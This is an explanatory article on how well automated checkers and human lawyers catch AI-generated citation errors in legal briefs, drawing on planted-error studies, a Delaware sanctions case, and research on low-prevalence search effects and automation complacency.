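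A second model helps detect errors because it often makes different ones. When one Qwen model repeated an error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe of a second model's internal activity, and a larger model from another family seemed to help most. Their questions covered trivia and science, so the overlap in models' errors about court decisions may be larger or smaller.

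### How far to trust planted errors

Researchers plant errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. The disadvantage is that a catch rate depends on the particular set of errors as well as the checker. Belikova and Rykov make this argument about tests of hallucination detectors in general in *Mycelium* (2026), and warn against comparing scores from tests that collect or label errors differently.

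Some of the planted legal errors were easier to catch than real ones. Liu and colleagues created nonexistent cases by citing made-up series of law reports, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. The invented cases that reach courts often cite real series with plausible numbers, so GPT-5's 100% catch rate may not apply to them. The misstated holdings that language models wrote are more realistic, though they are single sentences rather than arguments from a brief.

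Others may not have been errors. The legal analysts who judged samples from Verma's two collections agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the changed pages probably still supported the statement, and a model that correctly accepted one would have been marked wrong. The true catch rates for wrong pinpoints could therefore be somewhat higher than the published rates.

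Real misgrounded citations could also be harder to catch than planted ones. A page number changed at random isn't chosen to look convincing, whereas a drafting model may cite a case because it resembles support. If the checker also accepts resemblance as support, it could miss the same errors. Verma ran a small test with closely connected cases, replacing each cited case with one that it had distinguished or criticized. With the ordinary prompt, the models caught 68–100% of these replacements, a higher share than they caught of the wrong pinpoints in opinions, although Verma suggests that the replacements may be harder to detect. Each set had only about 35 examples.

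Outside law, *HalluPeer* (2026) did test a detector on natural errors after training it only on planted ones. The test used 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, in which human annotators had identified 20 false statements by reviewers. The detector found all 20, but with so few examples, its true catch rate could still be as low as about 85%. Its false alarm rate was 22.1%, so it also flagged roughly 250 sound reviews.

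## 2025 and 2026: what human reviewers catch, and whether they check less

In January 2026, a Delaware lawyer corrected a brief by removing the quotation marks, the most visible part of the error, from false statements that he left in the text. The case was *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in the state's Court of Chancery. The judge, Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, described the events in an order of July 1. The plaintiffs filed a brief that their side had revised with generative AI. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations, attributed this to a paralegal's review, and filed the corrected brief.

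For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a 2002 decision of the same court, for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organizations they serve. That principle does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

When the defendants' lawyers complained about the correction, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the cited authorities "are real" and support the arguments. A database lookup would have confirmed that *Perconti* is real, but not that it supports the arguments. A text search would have helped less once the quotation marks were gone, because nobody expects a paraphrase to match the opinion's exact words. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-5 agent missed about 5% of altered quotations and 17% of misstated holdings.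 If those rates applied here, deleting the quotation marks would have more than tripled an error's chance of going undetected.

This fits the definition of displacement, except that a person caused it, not a model. The opponents had complained about fabricated quotations, among other things, and deleting the quotation marks meant the brief no longer contained any. The lawyer in *Couvrette* who deleted fake cases but kept the law attributed to them did much the same.

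Will ordered the lawyer to explain why he had kept the false statements, and whether he had read the opinions before filing the correction. He and his firm apologized and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In a November 13 opinion, Will ordered him to pay the court $2,500 for carelessly failing to verify the brief. She did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, notes that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

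### Catch rates for people

No published study appears to measure how often lawyers catch each kind of citation error. Williams (2026) describes the same gap in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's court rules and guidance on AI. Existing studies measure how often legal AI tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to notice. The catch rates of 95% and 40% in the earlier examples are therefore guesses.

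Lawyers do describe the difference those guesses assume. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answer might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that turns out to say something else. But interviews can't show what share of errors lawyers catch, because people can only describe the errors they noticed.

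Court files sometimes show both the errors an opponent flagged and those a judge found. In a dispute between Lifetime Well and IBSpot.com, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in a motion by IBSpot.com. Lifetime Well's reply flagged one of them, a quotation that did not exist in the cited opinion. The judge had already begun drafting an order about the errors, and waited to see whether Lifetime Well's lawyers would use false citations too. Lifetime Well's lawyers may have noticed more than one error and thought a single example was enough, so one in eight is the minimum share they noticed.

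The best evidence on finished legal work is the randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues. Students who used o1-preview handed in more hallucinations than students without AI, while those who used Vincent AI did not. The o1-preview result shows that students don't reliably remove a model's errors even when they know their work will be graded. But a model's errors reach the finished work only if students leave them in, so counting hallucinations in submitted work doesn't show whether Vincent AI made few errors or made errors that were easy to check because the sources were at hand. The graders could also have overlooked some misgrounded citations, which would make every group look better than it was.

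To measure detection alone, researchers have to give people drafts with known errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed them caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors. Lawyers checking briefs work under different conditions, since they face opponents who want to discredit what they file. Still, the result suggests that a 40% catch rate for subtle errors is not a pessimistic guess.

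### Errors that leave nothing to check

The same physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. In law, an omission might be a binding decision the brief should have addressed. Williams points out that nothing in the text leads a reader to the omission, so the reader can find it only by redoing the research.

Automatic checkers are especially bad at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested them on AI-written notes of medical consultations, each paired with a clean version of the same note. A standard method called G-Eval scored the faulty note lower 89% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but 57% of the time when a fact was missing (chance is 50%). The checker did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the best version caught 37% of notes with an omission,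 at a false alarm rate of 6%.

A citation filter can create errors of this kind. If one of the 105 sound citations that GPT-5.4 deleted in the earlier calculation was the client's best authority, the filtered brief is weaker. That would also be displacement, because no check of the remaining citations can find the omission.

### Trust in irrelevant citations

Magesh and colleagues worried that a citation makes an answer look already checked. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations reported less trust.

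The experiment measured people's self-reported trust, not how many false answers they accepted. People also chose whether to open a citation, so some may have opened it because they already had doubts. Even so, the result is evidence against expecting readers to notice when a citation is irrelevant. A random citation is much cruder than the ones in Verma's tests or in *Leiske*, where the real case involved a related subject.

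Convincing answers can lead reviewers to accept more wrong answers even when they put in as much effort as before, as happened with the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Reduced checking would add to this effect, but it needs separate evidence.

### The low-prevalence effect

The best-known reason to expect people to check less comes from research on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, somewhat as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were just as easy to see when they were rare, but people had learned that the answer was usually "nothing here" and gave that answer sooner.

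A follow-up by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that false alarms fell as misses rose. This suggests people mostly became less willing to report a target rather than less able to see one. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. A law firm could try something similar by adding known bad citations to drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

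The effect also occurs with email. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle emails of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious, and detection got worse as the malicious emails became rarer. But in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Many of the misses were hasty responses that people immediately wanted to correct. A lawyer reading a brief can go back, so the effect may be weaker there.

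In the opening example, a drop of five percentage points in reviewers' catch rate for misgrounded citations was enough to cancel the filter's benefit. In the 2005 experiment, a tenfold fall in prevalence raised the miss rate by roughly 13 or 14 points. The filter in the example cut the total number of errors from 120 to 63, which would raise the miss rate by about 4 points if the same relationship held. It cut the number of errors that reviewers found from 81 to 27, which would raise the miss rate by 6 or 7 points. The second estimate seems more relevant, since people can only react to errors they know about. Nobody has shown that the relationship carries over from cluttered images to legal citations, so these figures show only that an effect of the size seen in the laboratory would matter.

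The effect may not apply here, though, because the filter makes fabricated citations rare but leaves as many misgrounded ones as before. The experiments imply only that reviewers will miss a larger share of the few fabricated citations that survive. Whether they would also miss more misgrounded ones depends on whether they look for bad citations as one category or several. A reviewer who knows that the software filters out fake cases might even spend the time saved on reading real ones.

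Research in radiology suggests that removing obvious errors could help. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, added simulated nodules to chest X-rays and found that readers then missed more of the other abnormalities. Once they had found one abnormality, they were more likely to stop looking. A lawyer who finds a fake case in an opponent's brief may likewise stop there, which would fit Lifetime Well's single flagged quotation. The judges in *Whiting* responded instead by checking everything. How readers react probably depends on whether they need only one example to make a point or have to vouch for the whole document.

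### Automation complacency

People also monitor a machine less closely when it has been working well, which is called automation complacency. Unlike the low-prevalence effect, it depends on trust in a system and on how busy the person is. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people operate a flight simulator while an automatic system watched for engine faults. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do at the same time. A lawyer with a deadline who uses a citation filter that works steadily is in a similar position to the people who missed more failures.

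Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

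| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion, although the evidence was in front of them. Good suggestions raised the scores in the middle column, which explains part of the gap, so the table doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did with bad suggestions than they would have done alone. The experiment shows that people follow wrong advice, but not whether a run of good advice made them check less, because all of the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first.

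Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. It also cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them into errors on hard cases. A legal product could easily do the same, reducing errors overall but causing more of them where a reader most needs to be careful.

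The closest evidence from law comes from *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which surveyed 380 Indian law students on how thoroughly they verify AI output. Students who had encountered several fabricated citations rated their checking 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. This is consistent with the idea that people would check less if a filter removed fabricated citations. The other obvious explanation is that students who check more find more fabricated citations. The survey was taken at a single time, so it can't show which came first, and it relied on students' ratings of their own checking.

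Professional rules can also encourage lawyers to check less as visible errors become rarer. Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, permits less verification when earlier testing of a tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", as Williams notes. This is sensible only if the testing finds the tool's errors. A lawyer who tries a tool on a few familiar questions will mostly notice fabrications, so a tool with a good citation filter will pass. The lawyer would then have a reason to check less for the errors that the filter can't catch.

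Researchers could run a fairly simple direct experiment by giving two groups of lawyers the same briefs with the same misgrounded citations and adding fabricated ones to only one group's copies. If lawyers check less when they see no fabrications, the group without them should catch fewer of the misgrounded citations. If satisfaction of search matters more, that group should catch more.

### Sanctions, fees and the pressure to check

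Meanwhile, lawyers have new reasons to check AI output. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes courts that make the offending side pay for finding its errors. In one case, the plaintiff's attorneys blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier version of the brief. The court ordered them and their firms to pay the defendant's reasonable fees for identifying the fabricated citations and asking for sanctions. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify all AI-produced citations independently, and threaten sanctions that could end a case.

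It is hard to tell whether any of this works. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless filers. But AI use was growing too, so the number could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Charlotin's quarterly figures later fell, but better models could have caused that without anyone checking more.

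A written verification policy is not enough to keep hallucinated material out of court filings. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a law firm required independent verification of AI output, and one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway.

The pressure may also fall mainly on errors that are already easy to catch. New York's model rule, which judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, tells filers to "carefully review" AI-assisted work and ensure it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A lawyer who looks up every case has met the most specific part of that duty. Fees probably have the same effect, because a lawyer can prove in minutes that a case is invented, while accusing an opponent of misreading a real one may lead to an ordinary argument about what the case means. So publicity could have raised the catch rate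 substantially for fabricated citations but only slightly for misgrounded ones.

### The cost of opening the case

In most documents, lawyers can catch misgrounded citations inexpensively by opening each case and checking the cited page against the sentence. The ChatGPT documents that Liu and colleagues tested had about eleven case citations each. Assuming five minutes per citation, checking one document would take just under an hour, which costs little compared with a sanctions hearing. The longest brief in their collection has more than 1,000 authorities, so checking it would take over 80 hours, and few clients would pay for that.

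A reviewer of a long brief can start with a random sample. If a fifth of the citations are misgrounded, as in one of the earlier examples, a sample of ten will include at least one about 89% of the time, and finding it is a good reason to read the rest. If only 2% are misgrounded, the chance falls to about 18%, so finding none is weak evidence that the rest are sound. The reviewer also has to recognize a misgrounded citation, which takes more attention than confirming that the case exists and concerns the right subject.
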